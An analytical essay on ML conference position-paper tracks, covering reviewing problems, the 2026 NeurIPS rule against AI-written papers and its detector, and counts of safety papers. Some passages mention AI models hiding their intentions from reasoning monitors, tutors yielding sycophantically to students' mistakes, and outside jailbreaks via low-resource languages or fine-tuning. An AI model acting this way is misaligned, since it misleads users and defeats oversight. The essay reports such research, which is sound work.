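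Reviewers in the trial didn't stick to their first impressions. But the correction was easy to accept, because the graph was clear and the mistake was not theirs. A reviewer who has misread an argument would have to admit their own mistake, and may blame the author's writing instead.

The same paper cites a survey of authors at a 2017 security conference that had no rebuttals. About 20% of experienced authors and 30% of less experienced ones thought they could have persuaded the reviewers to accept their papers with a rebuttal. Authors are not neutral judges of this, so the true figures are probably lower.

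The chairs' worry about pressure on reviewers has some support from the NeurIPS main track, which kept its rebuttals. Its programme chairs noticed reviewers raising their scores just to end a long exchange with authors, while staying silent or critical in private discussions with the area chair. The word "bullying" is more questionable. Saleh, in *Peer review bullying threatens diversity, equity and inclusion*, uses it for the opposite problem, reviewers treating authors unfairly or aggressively. Saleh recommends a way for authors to report such behaviour, separate from appeals about scientific content, which a conference could provide without abolishing rebuttals. NeurIPS set up a similar adjudication process, and the following year's chairs credited it with uncovering some misconduct but called it "noisy".

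The pressure the main-track chairs described came from repeated exchanges. A single short reply, like the 4,000 characters ICML allowed in 2012, would have let authors correct a misreading without drawing reviewers into a long argument. The new chairs planned to bring back a discussion period for 2026, after authors complained that they could not talk to reviewers about possible changes.

### Missing reviewers and late decisions

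About 35% of the 2025 position track's reviewers were unresponsive, according to the 2026 chairs. The track promised every paper at least three reviews. If each reviewer independently had a 65% chance of delivering, a paper with three assigned reviewers would receive all three reviews only 27% of the time (0.65³), while a paper with five would receive at least three about 76% of the time. The 2025 chairs advised their successors to recruit and assign more reviewers than they needed.

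The chairs blamed the shortfall partly on the new format and on reviewers' uncertainty about what was expected of them. NeurIPS had said in its FAQ that it would post more concrete review criteria "shortly". The chairs later conceded that people had needed much clearer guidance, with examples.

Reviewers for the position track also risked fewer penalties. *Responsible Reviewing Initiative for NeurIPS 2025* (Koniusz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) announced measures against late and poor reviewing for the main track and the datasets track. Chairs could withhold reviews from authors who were late with their own reviewing, and could reject the papers of grossly negligent reviewers. The position track did not adopt these policies until 2026.

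The search for emergency reviewers delayed the decisions. The chairs first planned to notify authors on 18 September, then moved the date to 25 September, and announced the results by the end of the month. ICLR, one of the main alternatives for a rejected paper, closed abstract submissions on 19 September and paper submissions on 24 September. The original date would have given rejected authors one day to send ICLR an abstract, but the revised date fell a day after ICLR's paper deadline.

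When the chairs realised that their decisions would be late, they emailed authors and suggested preparing their papers for other conferences in the meantime. But NeurIPS's dual submission rules applied to the track, so anyone who wanted to submit the same paper to ICLR presumably had to withdraw it from NeurIPS first, without knowing that the chairs would accept only 8% of submissions.

The chairs apologised for missing their own dates and advised future organisers to pay more attention to other conferences' deadlines. For authors who waited, the next position track was ICML's, whose previous deadline was the end of January. An AI policy proposal submitted in May 2025 might therefore not reach a conference audience until the summer of 2026.

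## The 2026 NeurIPS track and its rule against AI-written papers

NeurIPS appointed new chairs for the second year of its position track, and they rewrote the call for papers. They judged papers on novelty, rigour and significance, as in the conference's other tracks, but to count as significant, a position paper had to contribute to a debate that is, or should be, of current interest to at least part of the NeurIPS community. Unlike their predecessors, they also wanted specialised topics, and gave "Virtual cell models must predict more than gene expression" as an example.

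Authors could support a position with reasoning, experiments, a synthesis of the literature or methods from other disciplines. However, they had to ground claims about machine learning systems in "appropriate technical research", and the chairs warned that an urgent or important position still needs a rigorous argument. AI safety papers are often about very large harms, but an author could not ask reviewers to accept weak evidence that current models deceive users just because deception might lead to a catastrophe.

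Claims about future systems are harder to ground in this way. Suppose an author argues that developers should not rely on reading a model's written reasoning to catch misbehaviour, because more capable models will learn to hide their intentions. The author can cite experiments on whether current models do this, but needs a separate argument for why the results would apply to stronger ones. The chairs let reviewers decide how much of such a claim must rest on experiments. Unlike ICML that year, they didn't require positions to be falsifiable, but asked authors to "invite discussion and refutation". A section on alternative views remained optional.

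The chairs announced that they would put more weight on how well authors argued and less on whether a paper was likely to start a discussion. This probably favours careful papers on narrow subjects more than provocative papers with weak support.

Authors also had to explain, in up to 250 words, why their paper belonged in the position track. The chairs could reject papers that clearly fitted another track, and authors could not switch after submitting. Writing the explanation gave authors a reason to check their choice of track first. Had the pilot required one, some people who sent it semi-technical papers might have chosen another track.

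To avoid another shortage of reviewers, the NeurIPS chairs recruited from a pool shared with the other tracks. They hoped this would broaden the reviewers' expertise and prevent anyone from getting a full load of papers in two tracks. The penalties for late reviewing now applied across tracks, so reviewing a position paper late could affect the reviewer's own main-track papers. The chairs scheduled the restored discussion between authors and reviewers for 27 July to 3 August.

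### What authors could use AI for

Authors could use AI tools in their research, but humans had to write most of the final paper. The call allowed AI in the main text only for "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes". Authors had to declare how they had used AI and confirm that they had followed the rule. Reviewers had to promise not to write their reviews with AI, a narrower restriction than ICML's ban on position reviewers using language models at all.

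In early June, the chairs, Alex Lu, Seth Lazar and David Rugamer, and two assistant chairs defended the rule in a NeurIPS (2026) post, *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track*. They argued that AI text is often slick but can depart from what the authors meant, and that authors who submit it unchecked leave the checking to reviewers. They added that even when the text is good, it is unclear who deserves credit for the ideas. The chairs accepted that an author could check every line and use AI only to rephrase human ideas, but a reader can't tell from the paper whether the author did so.

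### How Pangram scored the submissions

To check whether authors had followed the rule, the chairs used Pangram, a commercial AI detector whose maker agreed not to keep the papers. Pangram splits a document into windows, by default of about 250 to 350 words, estimates the probability that each one contains AI-generated text, and flags those above 0.75. A paper's score is the percentage of its windows that are flagged, so a paper can score 100% even if a person wrote some of the text.

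The chairs also scored papers from a NeurIPS track for datasets and evaluations, and from the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency (FAccT), which publishes papers similar in style to many position papers. The FAccT papers from 2022 served as a control because they predate ChatGPT.

| Papers | Scored 100% | Scored 90% or more | Scored 50% or more | Papers tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
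| NeurIPS position track, 2026 | 28.2% | 42.7% | 70.5% | 971 |
| NeurIPS position track, 2025 | 8.2% | 11.9% | 28.5% | 536 |
| NeurIPS evaluations and datasets track, 2026 | 2.1% | 9.3% | 43.7% | 996 |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2025 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 5.6% | 996 |
| FAccT, 2025 | 0% | 1% | 1% | 204 |
| FAccT, 2022 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 159 |

In the 2026 position track, 273 papers scored 100%. (The chairs give the number of submissions as 971 in this comparison and 969 elsewhere.) AI writing rose sharply in both NeurIPS tracks, but it was already far more common among position papers in 2025, before the track had its rule. The comparison with FAccT is less direct because the FAccT papers had been accepted, while the NeurIPS papers were submissions, many of which reviewers would reject.

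The chairs worried that long windows might exaggerate how much AI text a paper contained. For example, if every 300-word stretch of a paper included 100 words written by AI, Pangram might flag every 300-word window and give the paper a score of 100%. With 100-word windows that lined up with the AI passages, it would flag one window in three and give the paper 33%.

Shorter windows also give the detector less text. To measure the effect, the chairs had ChatGPT generate ten "position papers". All ten scored 100% on the default windows. With windows of about 100 words, they averaged 91% and seven scored at least 90%. With windows of about 50 words, the average fell to 61.8% and none reached 90%. The chairs chose 100 words as a compromise. This reduced the share of real submissions scoring at least 90% from 42.7% to 12.7%, and the share scoring 100% from 28.2% to about 2%.

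### Rejections and appeals

The chairs combined the scores with authors' declarations and records of other submissions. They desk-rejected 178 papers (18.4% of submissions), normally with no right of appeal. They asked authors for evidence that another 123 papers (12.7%) complied with the rule.

| Pangram score | Additional condition | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | Rejected without appeal | 77 |
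| 80% or more | An author had submitted several solo papers, at least one of them above this score, or had another desk rejection | Rejected without appeal | 79 |
| 50% or more | The authors declared that they had not used AI, or declared nothing | Rejected without appeal | 22 |
| 80% to 90% | None | Rejected unless the authors provided evidence | 123 |

These scores must come from the 100-word windows, since more than 400 papers scored at least 90% on the default windows. On the shorter windows, about 123 papers (12.7% of submissions) scored at least 90%, but the first row contains only 77. The chairs don't explain the gap. They may have counted the other 46 in the second row, if those papers also met its additional condition.

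The thresholds let many suspicious papers through. About 600 submissions scored at least 50% on the shorter windows, and the chairs acted against 301 of them. They let the other 300 or so proceed. Pangram had flagged between half and four fifths of the text in those papers, but their authors had admitted to using AI in some way.

Authors who could appeal had about two weeks to do so, until 15 June. They had to link to an online version of the paper with its edit history and identify three points in that history: the paper before any AI edits, the paper just after the most substantive AI edits, and the submitted version. They also had to show that AI had added no new substance between the first two points, and that humans had properly checked the text before submitting it. The chairs would consider "well-motivated equivalents".

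Suppose an author drafts an argument that companies should report AI accidents to a regulator, then asks a model to make it more readable. The author would have a good appeal if the edit history showed that the draft already contained all the premises and the reply to the main objection, and that the author later restored two qualifications the model had removed. If the first draft was a list of five headings and the reply to the objection first appeared in the AI edit, the appeal should fail.

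An author who wrote the paper without AI would find it harder to supply this evidence. They would have no AI edits to identify, and if they had worked in a single offline file, they might have no edit history at all. The call had asked authors to declare their use of AI but had not told them to keep earlier versions.

### Could the detector be wrong?

Two researchers publicly criticised the chairs' use of Pangram, and other sites then repeated their points. One had a submission desk-rejected from the track and posted on Reddit as Asleep-Requirement13. According to PulseAugur's *NeurIPS desk-rejects papers using uncalibrated AI detector*, an AI-generated summary of the post, the researcher argued that an uncalibrated detector is too unreliable for desk rejections. A detector is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 75% of the windows it rates at 0.75 contain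 AI text.

Calibration matters less here because the chairs used the scores to apply a cutoff, not as probabilities that authors had broken the rule. A cutoff can work well even if the probabilities behind it are inaccurate, as long as very few compliant papers score above it. The chairs therefore needed to know how often compliant papers scored above the cutoff.

The other critic, S. Berezin, wrote on LinkedIn that nobody had validated Pangram on academic machine learning writing before the chairs used it, as *NeurIPS 2026 Used an AI Detector to Reject Papers Without Validating It* reports. That overstates the problem, because none of the 159 FAccT papers from 2022 scored 50% or higher. The true error rate for similar papers could still be almost 2%, the usual 95% confidence limit, but is probably not much higher. The chairs also cited audits that put Pangram's false positive rate below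 0.1%, which would mean about one wrongly flagged paper in the whole track.

But this control has two weaknesses. The chairs published FAccT scores from the default windows but used 100-word windows to decide which papers to reject. More importantly, nobody had used ChatGPT to edit a paper published in early 2022, so the control doesn't test papers whose authors used AI for copy-editing, which the rule allowed.

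The chairs tested edited text separately, on a small scale. They took a random 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT papers and had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 change it in various ways. Pangram never flagged passages that had only been proofread or lightly copy-edited. It did flag the clearly forbidden cases, such as passages the model had written from a one-sentence plan. When the model completed a passage that a human had begun, Pangram never flagged it if the model had written 20% or less.

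Pangram made no errors on ten copy-edited passages, but its true error rate on such passages could still be as high as 26%. One person's style runs through a whole paper, so if Pangram misclassifies an author's edited prose as AI text in one place, it may do so throughout. If errors were independent, even a 26% error rate would make it almost impossible for Pangram to wrongly flag 80% of a paper's 50 or so windows. How often it wrongly flags whole papers depends mainly on how many authors have a style it misclassifies, and ten authors are too few to estimate that.

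A small error rate could affect a fair number of people. Suppose 70% of the 969 submissions, or 678 papers, complied with the rule. If the chairs' process wrongly caught 1% of them, about seven of the 301 papers would be compliant. At 5%, the number would be 34, more than one in ten. The FAccT control makes a 5% error rate unlikely for papers written without any AI, but the chairs have no comparable evidence for papers with permitted editing.

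The chairs also classed some common uses of AI as borderline, including heavy copy-editing and translation. For example, a researcher might write a paper in Korean and have a model translate it. The ideas would all be the researcher's, even though the model produced most of the English wording. The chairs wanted to know whether a human was responsible for the ideas, which a text detector can't determine.

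Asleep-Requirement13 also ran Pangram on papers by the track chairs and got scores between 24% and 69%. The article on the LinkedIn post attributes the 69% to a rejected submission, so Berezin's critics and supporters may have seen a different version. A score of 69% for a paper written before ChatGPT would be a clear false positive. For a more recent paper, the score might reflect real AI editing, and the chairs' thresholds would not have led to rejection if the authors had declared the editing.

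### Declarations and the burden of proof

The chairs' use of declarations looks circular. If authors say they did not use AI and Pangram gives their paper 55%, either the authors or the detector is wrong. The chairs took the disagreement as further evidence against the authors, which makes sense only if the detector is already reliable at that score. Papers with the same score whose authors admitted to using AI went on to review.

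The FAccT control provides a partial defence. Authors who declare no AI use are claiming that their paper is like one from 2022, and no paper from 2022 scored 50%. The defence doesn't work for authors who left the declaration blank, because they made no such claim and may have used AI only for permitted copy-editing. The chairs put both groups in the same row and did not report how many of the 22 papers belonged to each.

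The second row of the table raises a different problem. A doctoral student whose paper scored 82% could normally appeal, but would lose that right if a co-author had another desk-rejected paper. The co-author's record may be a reason to examine the student's paper more closely, but it is not a good reason to refuse to consider the student's edit history.

The chairs argued that authors should bear the burden of proof because they can document their writing more easily than the research community can investigate it. This is a reasonable rule for future years, since many online editors save earlier versions automatically, and the chairs expected such records to become standard. In 2026, though, they asked for the records after authors had finished writing, and they didn't give most of the authors they rejected a chance to submit any.

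ICML was more cautious when it looked for reviewers who had broken its rules. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (ICML, 2026) reports 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use language models but used them anyway. The organisers did not rely on general AI-text detectors, and a human checked every case. ICML then rejected 497 papers because the reviewers responsible for them had broken the rules. Its task was easier in one respect, because those reviewers had agreed to a complete ban, while NeurIPS had to distinguish permitted from forbidden editing.

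### Why position papers are more exposed

When a paper introduces a data set, reviewers can check the data for errors and run a model on it. The data may still be useful even if AI wrote the description badly. In a position paper, the written argument is usually the main contribution, so using AI to write the text may also let it determine the premises, the objections and the strength of the conclusion.

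A model that polishes an author's prose can also change the author's claims. An author might write that outside audits *can* reveal dangerous behaviour that a company has missed, and a model might change this to say that audits *reliably* reveal it. The new sentence reads better but needs much stronger evidence. An author who doesn't notice the change will submit a claim they never meant to make, and reviewers may spend hours criticising it.

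Position papers are also easy to generate. Someone with no data, laboratory or collaborators can ask a model for eight pages on why the field should regulate AI agents, and the result will have the expected sections and a plausible list of objections. Reviewers must read it closely to tell whether it contains an original argument. This may help explain why the position track had 13 times the share of papers scoring 100% as the evaluations and datasets track. The detector may also score argumentative prose differently from descriptions of data, but the low scores of the FAccT papers suggest that this is not the main reason.

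One alternative to examining the text is to question the author. *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心, describes a trial at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. In August 2026 Nihar Shah, one of its editors-in-chief, invited authors from ten papers that were due for desk rejection to talk to him. He met authors from seven. Three could not answer basic questions about their own papers, three could explain the general idea but struggled with technical details, and one answered everything. But Shah found a serious error in that last paper, and the journal rejected all ten.

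Such a conversation could work well for a position paper. An editor might ask which premise the author is least sure of, or what would follow if a particular objection were correct. An author who understood the argument would pass even after relying on AI for the writing, so a conference using interviews would enforce a different rule from the one NeurIPS chose.

The main obstacle is time. Shah spent 20 to 25 hours on eight papers, and at that pace, interviewing authors for all 123 papers in the appeal group would take 300 to 400 hours. Shah and three colleagues have also tested an automated exam called greCAPTCHA, which generates questions about a paper for its author to answer under supervision. They had 31 researchers take it on their own paper and on an unfamiliar one. The exam was fairly good at distinguishing researchers' own papers from unfamiliar ones, but its lowest reported error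 rate was about 20%, far too high to reject papers based on the exam alone.

### Decisions and missing results

The chairs planned to announce their decisions on 24 September 2026. No acceptance count for the track has been found, nor have the outcomes of the appeals. The newsletter that NeurIPS (2026) published on 8 November does not include the track's results. The conference programme or OpenReview may provide a count.

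After NeurIPS accepted only 40 position papers in the pilot, the chairs said they wanted acceptance rates to be more consistent across tracks. Matching the main track's 2025 rate of 24.5% would mean accepting roughly 160 to 240 papers, depending on how many appeals succeeded and whether the rate includes desk-rejected papers.

The appeal outcomes would be especially useful for judging the detector. If most of the 123 papers had convincing edit histories, Pangram was giving many compliant papers scores of 80% to 90%, and some of the 79 papers rejected without appeal were probably compliant too. A low rate of successful appeals would be harder to interpret, because authors may have withdrawn their papers or failed to keep earlier drafts.

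## What kinds of position papers get reviewed and how many concern safety

Yang and colleagues examined 191 papers from the two 2025 position paper tracks, 113 accepted and 78 rejected. They concluded that most proposed improvements to existing practice and that the tracks should ask for more new directions. They did not sort the papers by topic, so finding the share about AI safety requires a separate count of titles.

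### Four kinds of claim

Yang and colleagues had a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, classify each paper three times, and they kept the majority answer.

| Claim type | What the paper does | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reformist | Proposes a change to an existing practice | 143 | 74.9% |
| Normative | Proposes a direction, task or commitment not yet pursued | 33 | 17.3% |
| Descriptive | Describes the field without saying what it ought to do | 11 | 5.8% |
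| Predictive | Makes a testable forecast | 4 | 2.1% |

Most papers at both conferences were reformist (79% at ICML and 71% at NeurIPS). Normative papers were about twice as common at NeurIPS (23%) as at ICML (11%).

A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the same claim type as Gemini for 85% of the papers, but it could see Gemini's answers. One person who could not see them agreed with Gemini on 81%, only six percentage points more than the 75% that would result from labelling every paper reformist. If the person used the four labels as often as Gemini did, they would agree by chance on about 59.5% of papers. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, would then be (0.81 − 0.595) / (1 − 0.595), or about 0.53, which is usually considered moderate. Even if every disagreement were a paper that Gemini had wrongly called reformist, most of the papers (56%) would still be reformist.

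The definition of "reformist" is a bigger problem. In the main text, a reformist paper adjusts or improves an existing practice. The instructions to Gemini defined it much more broadly, as a paper that proposes "a specific method, practice, or institutional change". The paper in the earlier example proposes that developers publish safety cases before using a model internally. Gemini could call it reformist because this is a specific institutional change, even though it would also be a new commitment for developers. Many strategic safety arguments similarly recommend institutions or policies, so some of the 143 reformist papers may propose new directions and be specific about how to pursue them.

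### Evidence and ratings

Yang and colleagues also scored how closely each paper's argument was tied to an "artifact", such as a data set, a benchmark or an experiment. A paper of pure argument scored 0, one that proposed a runnable experiment scored 3, one that carried out a study essential to its thesis scored 4, and one that released a data set or tool scored 5.

The average was 3.08 and the most common score was 4. Measurement studies were the main artifact in 88 papers, critiques of existing benchmarks in 44, proposed experiments in 32 and new data sets in three. Only 24 papers had no artifact. Most papers therefore included some empirical material, although the track did not require new results.

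Yang and colleagues found almost no relationship between papers' artifact scores and their ratings. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if papers with higher artifact scores always get higher ratings and 0 if there is no tendency either way, was 0.042 overall and close to zero within each conference.

They argue that errors in the artifact scores could not have hidden a meaningful correlation. This is doubtful, because random errors make a real correlation look weaker, and the two language models gave the same artifact score to only half of the papers. The scores also measure how much evidence a paper has, not whether that evidence supports the conclusion. A reviewer who gives a paper a low rating because its large experiment has little bearing on the thesis is paying attention to evidence, but that rating would weaken the correlation.

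### How two rating scales created a false effect

NeurIPS reviewers rated papers from 1 to 10 and ICML reviewers from 1 to 5, so combining the ratings without adjusting them will produce differences that have nothing to do with the papers.

A difference in average ratings between normative and reformist papers could come entirely from where they were submitted. NeurIPS accounted for 22 of the 33 normative papers but only 67 of the 143 reformist ones. If every NeurIPS paper had received a 6 and every ICML paper a 3, regardless of what it argued, the average rating would be 5.0 for normative papers and 4.4 for reformist papers.

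In an unadjusted comparison of the original ratings, normative papers scored higher than reformist ones by a statistically significant margin (*p* = 0.034). When Yang and colleagues doubled the ICML ratings, the averages were nearly equal, at 6.29 for normative papers and 6.24 for reformist ones (*p* = 0.99).

Doubling ICML's ratings is a rough correction, since ICML's lowest rating becomes a 2 while NeurIPS's lowest is a 1. Comparing papers within each conference avoids the problem. On the adjusted scale, normative papers were rated 0.25 points higher at NeurIPS and 0.04 points higher at ICML. These differences are too small to show that reviewers preferred normative papers, but they also give no reason to expect lower ratings for ambitious papers.

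### Why authors might write reformist papers

Yang and colleagues think reformist papers are common mainly because reviewers can check them more easily. In their account, busy reviewers prefer such papers, and authors learn to write what reviewers prefer. Machine learning's emphasis on measurement also favours reformist papers, because a direction nobody has tried offers little to measure. Career incentives favour them too, and new authors copy the papers they see.

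The ratings do not support the first step of this account, that reviewers prefer reformist papers. The audit found no advantage for these papers. Among the visible papers, the conferences accepted 64% of the normative ones and 59% of the reformist ones. Authors may still believe that reviewers prefer reformist papers and act on that belief, but the audit did not survey authors. There may also be more existing practices to fix than untried directions worth proposing.

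Yang and colleagues also blame vague review criteria, quoting "novelty, rigor, and significance". NeurIPS introduced those criteria in 2026, so they could not have influenced what authors submitted in 2025.

These results are harder to judge because the audit covers only 14% of the NeurIPS submissions and leaves out rejected papers that authors withdrew. If rejected normative papers were especially likely to be withdrawn, normative papers would look both rarer and more successful than they were.

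In 2026, ICML accepted at least four position papers that NeurIPS had rejected in 2025. ICML had also rejected one of them, on numerical precision in scientific machine learning, in 2025. The authors may have improved these papers, or different reviewers may have liked them more.

### The comparison with influential papers

Yang and colleagues compared the 2025 papers with their hand-picked list of influential papers, which includes "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The list also includes the papers that introduced AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network that led computer vision researchers to adopt deep learning, and the Transformer, the design behind most current language models. They argued that the listed papers gave other researchers something new to build on, test or dispute, while the 2025 papers more often criticised things that already existed.

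Their own classification gives this argument little support. Of eight influential papers, Gemini labelled four reformist, including "Concrete Problems", four descriptive, and none normative. A track with a large share of reformist papers may therefore still contain work that could change the field's direction.

Yang and colleagues reply that the type of artifact matters more than the type of claim. But four of the eight influential papers relied on either measurement studies (three) or a proposed experiment (one), and those two types make up 63% of the 2025 papers. The clearest difference is that three influential papers released new models and no 2025 paper did. Yang and colleagues say position papers don't need to release models, so this difference gives little support to their recommendation.

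### Four proposals and the case against them

Yang and colleagues propose four changes to the tracks:

1. Authors would state whether their paper is normative, predictive, reformist or descriptive. Reviewers would see the answer, but chairs would not use it to filter papers.
2. Authors would end their introduction with a sentence naming an observation or experiment that would undermine their main claim.
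3. Reviewers would use different criteria for different claims. For a reformist paper, they would ask whether the criticism is correct and the alternative practical. For a normative or predictive paper, they would ask whether the direction is specific enough to pursue, whether it is already mainstream, and what evidence would count for or against it.
4. The call for papers would say that the chairs particularly want new directions, testable predictions and positions that come with a new artifact.

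The second proposal would take little effort and help reviewers most. Almost none of the 2025 papers contained such a sentence, although Gemini could generate a possible refutation for every one. Some authors already do something similar. In a 2026 ICML paper, Utsav Gupta argues that authors who rely on commercial language models should publish small tests that reveal when those models have changed. Researchers could check Gupta's prediction that this would make results easier to reproduce and problems quicker to diagnose. Maria Perez-Ortiz also offers a "falsifiable claim" in a 2026 paper, that AI systems built without regard to their systemic consequences are more likely to worsen "systemic instability" than to reduce it. This claim would be much harder to test, because people would first have to agree on how to measure instability. Requiring such a sentence would at least expose this kind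 of vagueness.

The third proposal would help safety papers about future systems, because reviewers could ask whether a research direction is specific enough instead of demanding results that nobody can have yet. But the proposal depends on sorting papers correctly, and the human reader disagreed with Gemini on almost one paper in five. Authors could also choose whichever label had the easier criteria.

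One objection is that researchers have to criticise existing practice before they can set a new direction. A safety researcher, for example, may need to show that current tests miss deceptive behaviour before others will work on new ones. On this view, a track full of reformist papers is healthy, and new directions will follow. Yang and colleagues accept that criticism often comes first but doubt that new directions will follow without encouragement. Data from a single year cannot settle this, since new directions might appear two or three years after the criticism.

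Another objection is that many papers both criticise a practice and propose a direction, as in "This benchmark is useless, so we should measure something else." A third objection is that machine learning advances mostly by gradual improvement, so asking for bold directions would bring in speculative essays that nobody can act on. Yang and colleagues answer that ambitious papers should meet the same standard of evidence. This is reasonable, but it leaves open what that standard should be for papers about systems that do not exist.

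Yang and colleagues also argue for a position in the audit. By their own definitions, the audit is probably reformist, since they propose changes to an existing call and support them with a measurement study. They write that if claim type turns out to be a poor proxy for what they care about, they should replace it and keep the goal of rebalancing the tracks. Their count of claim types is useful even to readers who do not share that goal.

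### Safety papers accepted in 2025

dblp's *42nd ICML 2025* (2025), a page in a computer science bibliography, lists the 73 position papers ICML accepted that year, and Yang and colleagues list the 40 that NeurIPS accepted. The count below uses titles only and puts each paper in one class. It leaves out papers on fairness, privacy, copyright, the general quality of benchmarks, and reliability in medicine, unless the title mentions safety.

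| Class | What the title has to concern | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | Harm or loss of control on the scale of humanity | "Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment" (the only one) |
| Alignment theory or agendas | AI alignment, or what safety research should work on | "Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment"; "AI Safety Must Embrace an Antifragile Perspective" |
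| Evaluation and testing | Dangerous behaviour or security failures in AI systems, including how to test for them | "AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour"; "Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security" |
| Governance | Regulation, policy or binding duties meant to limit harm from AI | "Strong Consumer Protection is an Inalienable Defense for AI Safety in the United States"; "Prohibiting Generative AI in Any Form of Weapon Control" |

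Under this rule, 18 of the 113 accepted papers concern safety, or about one in six.

| Class | ICML 2025 | NeurIPS 2025 | Both | Share of all accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9% |
| Alignment theory or agendas | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3.5% |
| Evaluation and testing | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4.4% |
| Governance | 2 | 6 | 8 | 7.1% |
| All safety papers | 9 of 73 (12.3%) | 9 of 40 (22.5%) | 18 of 113 | 15.9% |

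Governance papers account for most of the difference between the conferences. The NeurIPS chairs preferred papers of broad interest, which may have favoured policy proposals. But there were only 40 papers, so two or three different decisions would have changed the share noticeably.

Only one accepted paper concerns catastrophic risk. This could be because reviewers dislike such arguments or because few authors submitted them. None of the 78 visible rejected papers has a title about a catastrophe, and about eight (10%) meet the rule for safety papers, including "Out of Control – Why Alignment Needs Formal Control Theory" at NeurIPS. Safety papers were therefore no more common among visible rejections than among acceptances, but this evidence is limited because most of the rejected NeurIPS papers are not visible.

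### Where the count is uncertain

Fifteen more accepted titles were borderline. They include "AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation", "Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem", and "The Right to Red-Team", which is about teaching schoolchildren to probe AI systems for faults. Two of the others discuss AI policy or regulation but concern machine unlearning, which is often a matter of privacy or copyright. Including all fifteen would bring the total to 33 papers, or 29%.

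A narrower definition of safety could exclude three of these papers. The rule includes the award-winning paper on the future of work because its title refers to what AI safety should prioritise. It also includes a paper that argues for regulating personalised AI content, which it compares to "digital heroin", and the paper on certified robustness, which concerns mathematical guarantees against manipulated inputs. Without these three, 15 papers would remain, or 13%. The share is therefore between about an eighth and three tenths, depending mostly on how broadly one defines safety.

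Abstracts would settle some of these cases, but they can mislead too. In 2026 ICML accepted a paper on whether image-recognition models rely on texture or shape. Its abstract mentions consequences for safety only in passing, but a count of every abstract containing that word would include it. "AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans" could instead be missed, because its title sounds like a general complaint about benchmarks. In the abstract, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that current evaluation steers developers towards replacing people, which many safety researchers would consider a safety concern.

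The count covers only 2025, so it cannot show whether safety papers are becoming more common. ICML accepted papers in several of the same classes in other years. ICML (2024) lists "Towards Unified Alignment Between Agents, Humans, and Environment" and a paper on standard licence terms restricting how people may use AI models. A conference guide from Mila (2024), a research institute in Quebec, includes "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models", another paper whose title does not make clear whether harm is its main concern.

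Enkelejda Kasneci and Gjergji Kasneci argued in a 2026 ICML paper that AI tutors are a safety risk when they agree with students' mistakes. They built a benchmark covering six subjects, in which a simulated student may insist that "my notes say I'm right" or ask the tutor not to say the answer is wrong. They tested two leading models and found that both sometimes gave in, though under different kinds of pressure. The paper comes close to what Yang and colleagues want from the tracks, because other researchers can run the same benchmark on a new model to see whether the problem remains.

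## A policy argument: legal protection for outside testers of AI models

Governance was the largest category of safety papers in the 2025 count, with eight. Two ICML position papers, published a year apart, argue that AI companies should protect outside researchers who test their models. The first was *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024). In 2025, a larger group that included several of the same authors also proposed a system for reporting the flaws that testers find.

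The 2024 paper first appeared as a preprint in March. In a blog post with the same title, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues released an open letter asking companies to adopt the paper's proposals. The ICML 2024 proceedings contain the final version, with "Position:" added to the title, and ICML's programme lists it as an oral presentation.

### Why testers risk losing their accounts

An AI company's usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model. A customer who breaks it also breaches the terms of service, so the company can close their account or sue. Red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults, can require breaking the policy. For example, a researcher testing whether a chatbot will explain how to build a weapon has to ask it for instructions, which the policy forbids.

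Longpre and colleagues' argument has five main premises:

1. Outside researchers find dangerous flaws that developers have missed.
2. Companies' terms forbid much of this research, and companies enforce them by suspending accounts.
3. The threat of suspension or a lawsuit deters researchers from testing models and publishing what they find.
4. Companies' own programmes for giving researchers access are too small and too dependent on the company's goodwill to fill the gap.
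5. Companies could protect honest researchers without making misuse easier.

The first premise has good support. Outsiders had shown, for example, that people could get around GPT-4's safeguards by writing in languages with little training data, and that customers could remove a model's safeguards by customising it through the developer's own service.

For the second premise, the authors compared the policies of seven companies in early 2024.

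| Company | Legal protection for outside testers | Explains how it enforces its rules | Gives reasons when it blocks a request | Lets users appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security and some safety research | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research only, at its own discretion | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Security research only, at its own discretion | No | No | No |
| Google | None | No | Partly | No |
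| Inflection | None | No | Partly | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | None, but allows stress testing if users report the results | No | No | No |

Security research here means looking for conventional faults such as unauthorised access to accounts, not getting a model to produce hate speech or dangerous instructions. The paper's text credits OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta with "bug bounties, and even safe harbors", but its table lists no safe harbour for Google and no bounty (a payment for reporting faults) for Anthropic. This small inconsistency doesn't affect the main finding that no company clearly protected all good-faith safety research.

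The third premise is the weakest. The authors knew of suspensions at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withheld most details to protect the researchers. Their one public example is an artist whose account Midjourney repeatedly suspended after he showed that its image generator reproduced copyrighted material. The rest of the evidence for deterrence comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues. They acknowledge that these conversations leave out anyone who gave up on safety research altogether.

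They also observed that most outside testing was of OpenAI's models and Meta's Llama 2, which researchers can download and run without an account. Researchers might choose a downloadable model because they fear suspension, but they might also choose it because they can examine it more thoroughly, so the pattern doesn't show how much the fear matters.

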